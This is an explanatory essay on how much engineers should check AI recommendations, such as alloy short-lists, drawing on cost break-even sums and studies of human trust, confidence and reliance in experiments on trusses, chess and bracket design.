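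Even if the list needed no screening, she would still have to do the 4-hour check, so the tool could make the job at most four times as fast. Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5, now an old model, took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast as it would without AI. If the expert also has to redo every draft that isn't better than their own, it goes only 1.12 times as fast. Instant drafts would raise the 3.6 limit only to 3.7.

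The time a tool saves also has to outweigh the time spent fixing any extra errors that get through. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the increase in the error rate to find the longest an error can take to fix before the tool stops being worth using. One of his examples is an experiment that tested consultants with and without GPT-4 on a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. With AI and some training in prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

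For each bracket, the tool saves 7 hours of work, worth €700 at €100 an hour. If a bad alloy costs €30,000, the tool loses money overall when it leads to more than 2.3 extra bad alloys per hundred brackets.

### What people have measured

Most measurements of checking time come from outside engineering design, and they vary a lot.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases. They rated the reports about as good as their own writing but reported no significant time savings. They were responsible for the reports, so they still had to check everything.

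*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a better outcome. Its system, SCILIRE, extracts data from scientific papers into a table, and scientists check the entries against the source PDFs or the supporting paragraphs. They preferred this to filling in an empty table, and one estimated that it had cut a job from two or three months to one. That is one person's estimate, but the difference from the physicians makes sense because comparing a number with the paragraph it came from is much quicker than finding the number.

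In software, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recalls its earlier finding that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. Lijo's reanalysis of the 246 tasks gives 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages. METR had trouble with its follow-up study because many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks the tools probably speed developers up more now (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026), but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

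The length of an answer doesn't reliably show how long it will take to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that a brief AI response can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long one on a familiar subject may be easy to assess. Testing the four-word claim that the bracket is "suitable for marine use", for example, could take months. Checking time also depends on expertise, since an expert may need minutes for a claim that takes a novice days.

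In some fields, software can do part of the checking. Celik and Al-Hashimi give the example of mathematics, where software can confirm that a proof follows from a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement matches the intended problem. Software can also check the bracket's stress calculation, but someone has to put a metal specimen in salt air to find out how it corrodes.

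An error also costs more to fix as more work depends on it. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checks not yet done when people start to build on an AI's output. They propose decision gates, where someone must either complete those checks or explicitly accept the risk. A wrong alloy costs little to replace while the bracket is a sketch, but much more once the firm has bought tooling. If the €400 check would be worth the money at either stage, she should do it before the firm orders the tooling.

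### Searching for what the list left out

An independent search for alloys that the tool omitted is worthwhile only if the chance that the list is missing a better option, multiplied by the value of that option, exceeds the cost of the search.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the short-list is missing a better alloy, which would save €10,000 over the life of the product. A 12-hour search at €100 an hour costs €1,200. If the search is certain to find the alloy when there is one, its expected value is €2,000 and it is worth making. If it has only a 50% chance of finding the alloy, its expected value falls to €1,000 and it isn't.

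A cheaper search can be worth doing even with a smaller chance of success. Rewording the brief and running the tool again might take half an hour, at a cost of €50. Even if that had only a one in ten chance of finding the missing alloy, it would be worth €200 on average.

The value of a better option depends heavily on how many parts the firm will make. An alloy that saves €1 per bracket is worth €1 on a one-off test rig, but it would be worth €4,000 per aircraft on the A380, which has about 4,000 such brackets in each set of wings.

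An engineer who runs a full independent search for every bracket spends the 12 hours she was trying to avoid, plus the time it takes to screen the tool's list. She can keep most of the time the tool saves by searching only when the stakes are high or the list looks odd.

### How checking less makes a tool look better

An engineer's belief about the tool's error rate affects how much she checks, which in turn affects what she learns about that rate. Suppose again that the tool is wrong 8% of the time and that a check finds 90% of errors. The table compares checking all 100 recommendations with checking one in five.

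| | Check all 100 | Check 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Errors missed | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Errors found per recommendation checked | 7.2% | 7.2% |

If she counts only the errors she finds, she will think the tool has improved fivefold, although it hasn't changed. She might even take 1.4% as its error rate, which is just below the break-even rate of 1.5%. She would then conclude that checking is no longer worthwhile, and stop. After that she would find no errors, which would seem to confirm her decision. A bad alloy may take years to crack, so she could go years without learning of the errors she missed.

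Dividing by the number of recommendations checked, as in the last row, and then by d corrects this and gives the true 8%. This works only if she picks which ones to check at random. If she checks only those that look suspicious, the rate will be too high.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. They learned how good an answer was only by checking it. Accepting it unchecked gave them a weaker signal that made the AI look better than it was. When Biswas made people more likely to accept unchecked answers after seeing colleagues do so, the measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Letting people see when colleagues checked answers reversed the effect. The optimistic signal is an assumption of the model, so the simulation is not evidence that real engineers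 learn this way.

Some survey evidence links meeting errors with checking, though it comes from ordinary users. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. Meeting errors may lead people to check more, but people who check more will also find more errors, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

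A firm can guard against a decline in checking by recording checks as well as errors. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI-written study materials at a university, recommends logging the time spent on verification and the changes made to each item, so that any decline shows up before it affects students. An engineering team could keep the same log for its short-lists.

### How much checking is enough

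Accident investigators often call people complacent when they fail to notice that an automatic system has gone wrong. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that calling them complacent blames the operator for what may be a fault in the system's design, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. Nobody can pay attention to everything at once, so even an ideal operator will miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki's work therefore gave researchers a stricter standard, which is to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that they looked less often than that.

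*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) points out that nobody can judge whether people over-rely on AI without defining how much information they should have sampled. Participants looked for faults with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Its wrong advice cancelled out the benefits of its correct advice, which might suggest over-reliance, but the researchers found little other evidence of it.

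For the bracket, the break-even rule defines complacency by the tool's error rate, regardless of whether the bracket later cracks. An engineer who skips the €400 check isn't complacent if the tool is wrong 1% of the time, but has checked too little if it is wrong 8% of the time.

But different models can give different standards for checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best way for people in a flight simulation to divide their attention among several tasks, one of them automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas the break-even rule depends heavily on the error rate. People with highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the ideal, but they improved over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

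### Whether people weigh the costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain by getting it right, and accept the answer unchecked when the effort isn't worth it.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers then changed the costs and benefits:

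- **Harder mazes.** When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones.
- **Easier checking.** Highlighting the AI's route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, but not in the easy or medium ones, where it saved less effort. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") helped less than highlighting it.
- **Obvious errors.** When the route changed colour after passing through a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
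- **Higher stakes.** Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In the fifth experiment, participants gave up more of their pay for a highlighted route when the maze was harder. Harder mazes raise c, highlighting lowers it, and the bonus raises L, and all the effects went in the direction that the break-even rule predicts. But little was at stake, and anyone could verify the right answer by looking, neither of which is true for an engineer choosing an alloy.

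*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) supports parts of this account. It found that programmers at hackathons normally preferred to review AI-written code in small pieces, but accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny under time pressure. An hour of checking uses up more of the remaining time when the deadline is close. The programmers also struggled to judge code in areas they didn't know well, which lowers d.

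People can check an AI's answer without finding many errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but over-reliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. An engineer who asks a recommender to confirm its own choice of alloy may likewise have very little chance of catching an error.

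Lijo tested the rule on an AI reviewer, where he could control the error rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked draft briefs that each contained nine financial figures. It was told to count 3 minutes for looking up a figure and 10 hours for missing an error, so checking all nine was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything at 10% and above. When he told it the rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when he told it the true rate. The reviewer corrected every error its lookups exposed, so wrong figures went out only because it checked too little. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows that a reviewer can follow the rule correctly and still fail because its estimate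 of the error rate is wrong.

Engineers probably don't do these sums, and instead check what they usually check or what they have time for. The rule is still useful because it gives the amount of checking that would have been worthwhile, which we can compare with what they actually do.

A bigger problem is that engineers rarely know p, the rate at which the tool is wrong. But the break-even rate doesn't depend on p, so an engineer only has to judge whether the tool is wrong more than 1.5% of the time. Showing that it isn't takes a long run of checked cases. If she is unsure, the costs favour checking. Checking when the tool is wrong only 1% of the time wastes €130 on average, while skipping the check when it is wrong 8% of the time wastes €1,760. Lijo finds a similar imbalance in his model of reading time. Counting missed errors as lost time, a reader who thinks the tool is ten times more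 reliable than it is can lose about 33 minutes per task, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7.

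## How experience with the tool changes an engineer's confidence

An engineer who uses a short-listing tool every week keeps revising her view of how well it chooses alloys and how well she chooses them herself. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that people's reliance on automation was strongly related to the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves (cited in Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, 2022). An engineer may therefore rely on a mediocre tool because she expects to do worse without it, or override even a good tool if she trusts her own judgment more.

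### Two experiments in which the AI's accuracy switched

Leah Chong, Jonathan Cagan, Kenneth Kotovsky and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied both beliefs in two experiments, one on chess puzzles (published in 2022) and one on trusses (2023). Trusses are frameworks of bars, like those that hold up some bridges. The researchers set how often the AI was right, so the results are about how people react to good and bad advice, not about any tool now in use.

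The truss experiment had 100 participants, all mechanical engineering students who had taken a course in mechanics. After three practice problems, they worked through 30 problems in five steps:

1. The student saw a truss and chose the change that she thought would most improve its strength for its weight.
2. The AI suggested a change.
3. She made a final choice, which could be the AI's suggestion or anything else.
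4. She learned whether her final choice was a good one, and gained or lost 5 points.
5. She rated how good she was at designing trusses, and how good the AI was.

For half the students, the AI was right 80% of the time on the first 20 problems and 20% of the time on the last ten. The other half had the less accurate AI first. Nobody told the students about the switch. The chess experiment also had 100 participants, 30 problems and a switch between 80% and 20% accuracy, according to *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

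Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarises the results of the truss experiment. Students' confidence in the AI changed when it did badly but not when it did well. Perhaps they expected a good AI, so 80% accuracy didn't surprise them. Their self-confidence didn't depend on the AI's accuracy at first, but it fell when the accuracy switched, whether the AI had got better or worse. Students were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had more confidence in the AI, and less likely if they had more confidence in themselves.

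In the chess experiment, a badly performing AI lowered people's self-confidence, and self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites the group's 2022 work as evidence that self-confidence may affect reliance more than confidence in the AI does.

### How a bad tool can keep its users

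Bad advice from an AI can make people think less of themselves. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute this to people often blaming themselves for the AI's poor performance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes the result as a vicious cycle in which people keep relying on guidance that doesn't work.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an engineer rates her confidence in the tool at 0.7 and in herself at 0.5, a difference of 0.2. She then approves a bad alloy that the tool short-listed. Afterwards she lowers her rating of the tool to 0.6, but she also thinks she should have spotted the problem, so she lowers her rating of herself to 0.3. The difference is now 0.3. If her reliance on the tool rises with this difference, she will rely on it more than before, even though she trusts it less.

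The feedback in the experiments made this mistake easy because participants learned only whether their final choice was good. A student who accepted a bad suggestion and lost points could blame the AI for suggesting it or herself for accepting it. If she rejected the suggestion, she didn't learn whether it would have been better than her own choice.

Engineers usually get feedback that is harder still to interpret. Airbus's own account of why the A380 brackets cracked changed within six months.

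The evidence for self-blame is stronger for chess than for design, since the truss students who started with the bad AI were no less confident in themselves until the switch. But *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) also suggests that a tool can change how people rate themselves. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI expressed and stayed there after they stopped working with it, regardless of how accurate they were. Immediate feedback weakened the effect, but engineers rarely get immediate feedback when they choose an alloy.

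### Confidence and competence

Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan re-examined the first 20 truss problems, before the switch, to see whether confident or competent students made better use of the AI. They measured competence by scoring the choices students made before seeing any advice. Students gained or lost 5 points per problem, so scores could range from −100 to 100. The average was −36 in the group with the good AI and −34 in the group with the bad one, which means the students were right about a third of the time. Accepting every suggestion would have raised this to 80% with the good AI and cut it to 20% with the bad one.

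| Relationship | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence and share of suggestions accepted | Not significant | Confident students accepted fewer, at most stages |
| Self-confidence and final score | Not significant | Confident students scored higher, after the first few problems |
| Competence and share accepted | Not significant (−0.03) | Not significant (−0.04) |
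| Competence and final score | Not significant (0.11) | Competent students scored higher (0.33) |
| Self-confidence and competence | Competent students were more confident | Mostly not significant |

The numbers in brackets are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. With the bad AI, confident students did better, probably because they ignored more of its advice. That isn't evidence that they could tell good suggestions from bad ones. In that group, confident students were mostly no more competent than the others.

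Surprisingly, competence had no visible effect on how many suggestions students accepted. The share accepted measures how often students agreed with the tool, so it doesn't show whether skilled students accepted better suggestions. The study could also easily have missed a weak relationship, because with 50 students in each group, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant.

Chong and colleagues also suggest that the students were overconfident. Self-confidence averaged between 0.39 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they rescaled competence to 0.18 and 0.17 for comparison. Those two competence figures seem to be miscalculated, because the original scores of −36 and −34, on a scale from −100 to 100, convert to 0.32 and 0.33. Self-confidence is still higher than the corrected figures, but by much less. The comparison is also doubtful because a student who calls herself "neutral"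 at designing trusses, which counts as 0.5, isn't claiming to be right half the time.

### People who overrate their own skill

There is better evidence of overconfidence elsewhere, and frequent feedback doesn't necessarily cure it. Chess players have a public rating that changes with their results. Heck and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 of them and still found players who overrated their skill, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*

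People who overrate themselves can end up relying too little on an AI. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions and an AI adviser. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI significantly less than the others. A tutorial that showed people the right answers and explained their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, and those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately. But those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial, possibly because they learned how good they were and concluded that they were better than the AI.

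Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to calibrate people's self-confidence, so that those who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. They measured calibration error by grouping each person's answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an engineer makes ten choices at 90% confidence and gets seven right, and makes ten at 60% and gets six right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so her calibration error is 10 points.

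They compared three ways of reducing this error: asking people to think of reasons why they might be wrong, asking them to treat their answers as bets, and showing them how well calibrated they had been. The first and third worked, but people found the first more demanding and liked it less. They then tested calibration with an AI adviser. Calibration reduced under-reliance and improved performance, but did not reduce over-reliance.

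That makes sense, because an engineer's knowledge of her own weaknesses doesn't help her see when the tool is wrong. If she learns that she is worse at choosing alloys than she thought, she has a reason to stop rejecting the tool's sound candidates in favour of her own. But she needs evidence about the alloy itself to reject an unsound candidate. Neither experiment involved engineering design, so the size of these effects among engineers is unknown.

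### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have found two opposite reactions to advice from algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the human alternative. Logg and colleagues (2019) described algorithm appreciation, in which lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews both. The two findings are compatible, since aversion as first described starts when people see the algorithm fail. People also lose confidence in an AI faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistakes, according to He and colleagues.

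Later work has tried to predict which reaction will occur. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People had a modest preference for AI (0.27 standard deviations) when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision did not need to account for an individual's circumstances. When either condition was not met, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for diagnosing skin cancer because they want someone to consider their own case.

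Choosing an alloy for a bracket is an impersonal task, so on this account an engineer's reaction to the tool should depend mostly on whether she thinks it is more capable than people. An engineer who sees her bracket as a special case might still resist it, although the studies don't test that.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and often results from how researchers study it. A finding from 2015 may therefore be a poor guide to how engineers react to current tools.

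*When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people became less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was important, even though it was recognisably better than a human expert. High stakes are a good reason to check a tool's first choice more thoroughly, but not to replace the tool with something less accurate.

Expertise seems to increase aversion to algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier findings that this aversion is often stronger among domain experts. But experts may have reasons for it that lay people lack. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, investment experts believed that AI could make good use of explicit knowledge but were less sure that it could use tacit knowledge, which people learn by experience and find hard to write down. An engineer may well be right to make a similar distinction, accepting the tool's figures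 for strength but doubting its predictions about what her workshop can weld.

Experts improve on an algorithm in some settings but not in others. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used an algorithm to decide which students needed help. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. In other settings, experts who could use their own judgment did not correct the algorithm's errors.

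*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when the people were better than the AI to begin with. An expert's self-confidence therefore helps if she really is better than the tool at the task and does harm if she isn't.

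### How many clean cases it takes

Even an unbiased engineer would learn slowly from her own experience. If the tool's first choice is wrong with probability p, independently each time, the chance of n error-free cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

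| Error-free cases | Time at one use a week | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of such a run if the tool is wrong 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 weeks | 26% | 43% |
| 30 | 7 months | 9.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 2 years | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 4 years | 1.5% | Almost zero |

Ten clean cases are weak evidence that a tool is reliable, because a tool that is wrong 8% of the time would produce ten in a row 43% of the time. The €400 check on the bracket's alloy breaks even at an error rate of 1.5%. To show that the tool's rate is lower than that, the engineer needs about 200 clean cases, which takes four years at one use a week. If one case turns out to be an error, she needs about 315 cases, or six years.

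A case counts as error-free only if her check would have found an error. If the check finds 90% of errors, she needs about 220 clean cases instead of 200. If it finds only 5%, as a strength test might when the error is one that causes slow cracking, she needs about 4,000, or 77 years of weekly use. She could wait to see whether the brackets crack, but then she would have to wait years before counting each case.

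Engineers can learn faster by pooling their cases. Ten engineers who each use the tool once a week and keep a shared log will have 200 cases after 20 weeks. The cases have to be similar, though, so each kind of job and each property needs its own count.

A few early errors can show that a tool is unreliable sooner than a run of correct results can show that it is reliable. If the true error rate were 1.5%, the tool would make two or more errors in its first ten cases less than 1% of the time. An engineer who quickly loses confidence after two such errors is therefore being reasonable, and she should keep checking the tool's results. She makes the mistake that Dietvorst and colleagues described only if she goes back to a method that is wrong more often.

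### What she learns from in the meantime

Before she has real evidence about a list, the engineer can see whether it looks right to her. Guo, Borghini and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Gen AI Co-Design*, studied this kind of reaction in 12 architectural engineering students who used an image generator to design a small dwelling. The students thought aloud for an hour each and made 896 comments related to trust. The researchers looked for moments when an image matched or didn't match what a student had in mind, and noted whether trust rose or fell. They identified 23 factors in trust, including whether the AI had understood a sketch, how plausible the image was and how consistent the results were.

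Agreement with the designer's intention is a fair test of an image, because the designer decides what it should look like, but it is a weaker test of an alloy. If the tool lists an engineer's two favourite alloys first, she will probably become more confident in it, even though the list may only match her habits.

As an engineer gains experience with a tool, her agreement with it also becomes weaker evidence that it is right. *The Confidence Equation*, a paper in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people rated companies' credit with advice from an AI. Over three sessions, their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions, and their accuracy improved. They seem to have learned from the AI, which is good if it is right. But an engineer who has learned from a tool that undervalues an alloy may come to undervalue it too, and then her agreement with the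 tool isn't an independent second opinion.

### When an update changes the tool

An engineer who uses a recommender once a week takes about four years to see 200 cases. In that time, the supplier may replace the tool's language model several times, and cases from the old version may not apply to the new one.

The truss experiment was an extreme version of this. After 20 problems at 80% accuracy and ten at 20%, a student who judged the AI by its whole record would have seen 18 good suggestions in 30 and put its accuracy at 60%, when it was now 20%. Looking only at the last ten would give the right figure, but an engineer who uses only recent cases has few to judge from, and she can choose them sensibly only if she knows when the tool changed.

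An update can also make her knowledge of the tool's weaknesses out of date. If she has learned to ignore its corrosion ratings and a new version fixes them, she will reject good advice. If the new version misreads units that the old one handled correctly, she will accept strength values she ought to check. And if the self-confidence result from the truss experiment applies to real tools, an unannounced update could make her doubt herself even if it improves the tool.

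A firm can supplement its engineers' personal experience by keeping a few hundred past design briefs for which it knows which candidates met the requirements, and running the tool on all of them again after each update. This could provide in a day as many cases as a weekly user would collect in four years. The 3/n bound then applies to the new version, provided that the old briefs resemble the new work and that nobody has tuned the tool on them. The bound covers only errors that the firm's records can reveal, so an alloy that hasn't cracked yet would count as a success.

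### When nobody knows the right answer

For some choices there are no such records, because nobody knows which alloy was best. The stability tests that Vardi and Sedoc propose offer a partial substitute. They sort recommendations into four categories according to how much the question can change before the recommendation does. For the bracket, the tests would work like this:

- **No warrant.** The tool's preference between two alloys changes when the engineer repeats the question or lists the alloys in a different order.
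- **Conditional warrant.** The preference survives those tests but changes when she adds a reasonable detail, such as months parked in humid air.
- **Basic warrant.** It survives added detail but changes for a related job, such as a bracket on another type of aircraft.
- **Strong warrant.** It survives all of these.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 40 questions that experts had sorted by how widely a recommendation should hold. In all six models, the method's average category rose or stayed level as the experts' category rose, and the trend was significant in five. The category depends on the model, so the engineer would have to repeat the tests after an update. She can't replace the tests by asking the tool how sure it is, because a model may express high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when she asks again.

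Even a well-supported alloy needs checking. A result that depends on the conditions the engineer describes may be more useful, because it can help her decide what to check. If the tool ranks a different alloy first when she mentions humid air, she should find out how long the bracket will be exposed to it, then consider paying for the corrosion test.

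## Experiments on when engineers follow or reject a suggestion

In an experiment close to the bracket example, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (*Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, 2025) showed each participant 30 pairs of designs for a bracket that supports a jet engine. An AI suggested one design in each pair, and the participant chose the one she thought was better. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control how often it was right.

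The designs came from 381 entries to a General Electric competition that asked engineers to design a bracket, balancing its weight against its strength. Participants could turn a 3D model of each design around, see how it bent under load, and read its mass and maximum displacement from a graph. Maximum displacement is how far the bracket moves under the worst load, so less is better. In 2021, 33 people weighed mass against displacement. In 2023, another 57 also had to consider how long each bracket would take to 3D-print. About half of the 57 saw an explanation of the AI's choice, in the form of a similar design that it would also have suggested.

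### How the researchers decided which bracket was better

A heavy, stiff bracket and a light, flexible one may both be good designs, so the researchers used Pareto ranking to compare designs. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the first Pareto front. The second front is made up of the designs that are undominated once the first front is removed, and so on until every design has a front. The table shows this ranking for four brackets, with invented figures.

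| Bracket | Mass | Displacement | Front with two objectives | Print time | Front with three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 kg | 0.5 mm | 1 | 8 hours | 1 |
| B | 1.2 kg | 0.3 mm | 1 | 9 hours | 1 |
| C | 1.1 kg | 0.6 mm | 2 | 5 hours | 1 |
| D | 1.4 kg | 0.7 mm | 3 | 10 hours | 2 |

With two objectives, low weight and high stiffness, A and B share the first front because A is lighter and B is stiffer. C is on the second front because A is both lighter and stiffer than C.

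B therefore ranks above C, even though C is lighter. A participant who saw only B and C, and cared most about weight, could sensibly choose C, but the researchers would count that as a mistake. In the experiment, the paired designs were at least four fronts apart, so the differences were larger than in this example. Even so, some of the AI's correct suggestions were worse than the alternative on one objective.

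Adding print time moves C to the first front, because C prints faster than A and A no longer dominates it. Each extra objective gives a design another way to avoid being dominated. Sorting the 381 designs by two objectives produced 21 fronts, while sorting them by three produced 11, the largest of which held 88 designs.

The AI suggested the design on the better front in 15 of the 30 pairs and the one on the worse front in six. In the other nine, both designs were on the same front and the suggestion was arbitrary. Excluding those nine, the AI was right in 15 of 21 pairs (71%).

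### How often people followed the advice

The figures below are medians.

| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when one design was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better design when the advice was right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better design when the advice was wrong | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Chose the better design overall | 76% | 76% | 75% |
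| Followed an arbitrary suggestion | 78% | 45% | 44% |
| Participants' estimate of the AI's accuracy | 70% | 70% | 60% |

With two objectives, people scored 83% when the advice was wrong and 73% when it was right. The difference was significant when the researchers compared participants' scores, but not in a model that also allowed for differences between the pairs. Only six pairs came with wrong advice, so one or two easy pairs could have caused the difference. The examples had no detectable effect on people's choices.

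People's trust in the AI was quite well calibrated on average. Their estimates of its accuracy were close to the true 71%, although their only feedback was their total score on four practice pairs. But they couldn't tell from the overall accuracy which suggestions were right, and they still rejected about a quarter of the good ones.

### Whether they relied too little

When one design was better, participants followed the AI's advice 57% or 62% of the time. Nandy and colleagues conclude that participants underused the advice, because the expected rate was 71%. But 71% is the rate for someone who always chose the better design, while someone who always did what the AI suggested would follow it 100% of the time.

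Suppose a participant ignores the AI and chooses the better design 76% of the time. She will agree with the AI in 76% of the 15 pairs where it is right and 24% of the six where it is wrong, which comes to about 13 of the 21 pairs, or 61%. The participants' actual agreement rates, 57% and 62%, are close to that. Mistakes alone could therefore explain the low rates, so they don't show that people were biased against the AI.

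The medians for the two-objective experiment also fit together well enough to describe a typical participant:

| | Advice right (15 pairs) | Advice wrong (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 11 | 1 |
| Rejected it | 4 | 5 |

She under-relied four times, by rejecting correct suggestions, and over-relied once, by accepting a wrong one. She still got 16 pairs right, compared with 15 if she had followed every suggestion. Five of the nine suggestions she rejected were wrong, so accepting a few more of them at random would probably have lowered her score. To do better, she needed to recognize the four correct ones.

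People who are worse at a task than the tool would do better if they relied on it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside engineering, the AI was right 75% of the time, but people accepted good advice or overrode bad advice in only 62% to 67% of cases, so they would have done better by accepting all of it. People improved when the researchers showed the advice in more detail, but almost exactly as much as they would have by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

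The biggest gap in the bracket experiment is that nobody chose without advice. Participants scored 76%, but without a comparison group, that score doesn't show whether the advice helped, hurt, or made no difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, included such a group. People who saw a wrong suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw no suggestion, so the AI must have caused some of those mistakes.

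It would also have helped to ask the bracket participants to choose once before they saw the suggestion, as Schemmer and colleagues do. The researchers could then have told whether a participant who rejected a good suggestion had kept to her own view or changed her mind.

### When the two designs were equally good

The clearest sign that the AI influenced people comes from the nine pairs in which neither design was better. When there were two objectives, people chose the suggested design 78% of the time, while the researchers expected 50% by chance.

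Nandy and colleagues call this over-reliance, but by their own ranking the suggestions weren't wrong. The engineers lost nothing by following them and may have saved time. Such reliance would matter if an engineer had a good reason to prefer the other bracket and the suggestion led her to reject it.

The 78% might also reflect how the designs were paired, if everyone would have preferred the same design in each pair without advice. In that case, if the researchers assigned the nine suggestions at random and showed everyone the same ones, there was a 9% chance that at least seven would match the preferred design. However, most people followed the suggestion even when the suggested bracket was the less stiff of the two, which counts against this explanation. A group without advice would have shown how often people chose the same designs anyway.

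### When the engineer's priorities differ from the tool's

The AI's ranking gave all the objectives equal weight, and some participants scored badly because they weighted them differently. Several put strength first because the bracket was for an aircraft. When there were three objectives, they often rejected a correct suggestion if the design was lighter and quicker to print but bent more.

They had good reason to do so, since engineers normally treat strength as a constraint rather than trading it against weight. One of the most accurate participants asked for a maximum deflection, saying it would have helped them choose better. In the invented example, only bracket B meets a limit of 0.4 mm. Brackets A, B and C all meet a limit of 0.65 mm, and A is the lightest of the three. The Pareto ranking puts A and B level, so the engineer can't use it to choose between them until she sets the limit.

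The researchers also told participants to consider strength but gave them displacement, which measures stiffness. A bracket that hardly bends may still crack where the stress is concentrated. Some participants looked at how the stress was distributed, which the simulated AI did not take into account. The researchers' scoring would count that as a mistake whenever it led participants to choose the lower-ranked design.

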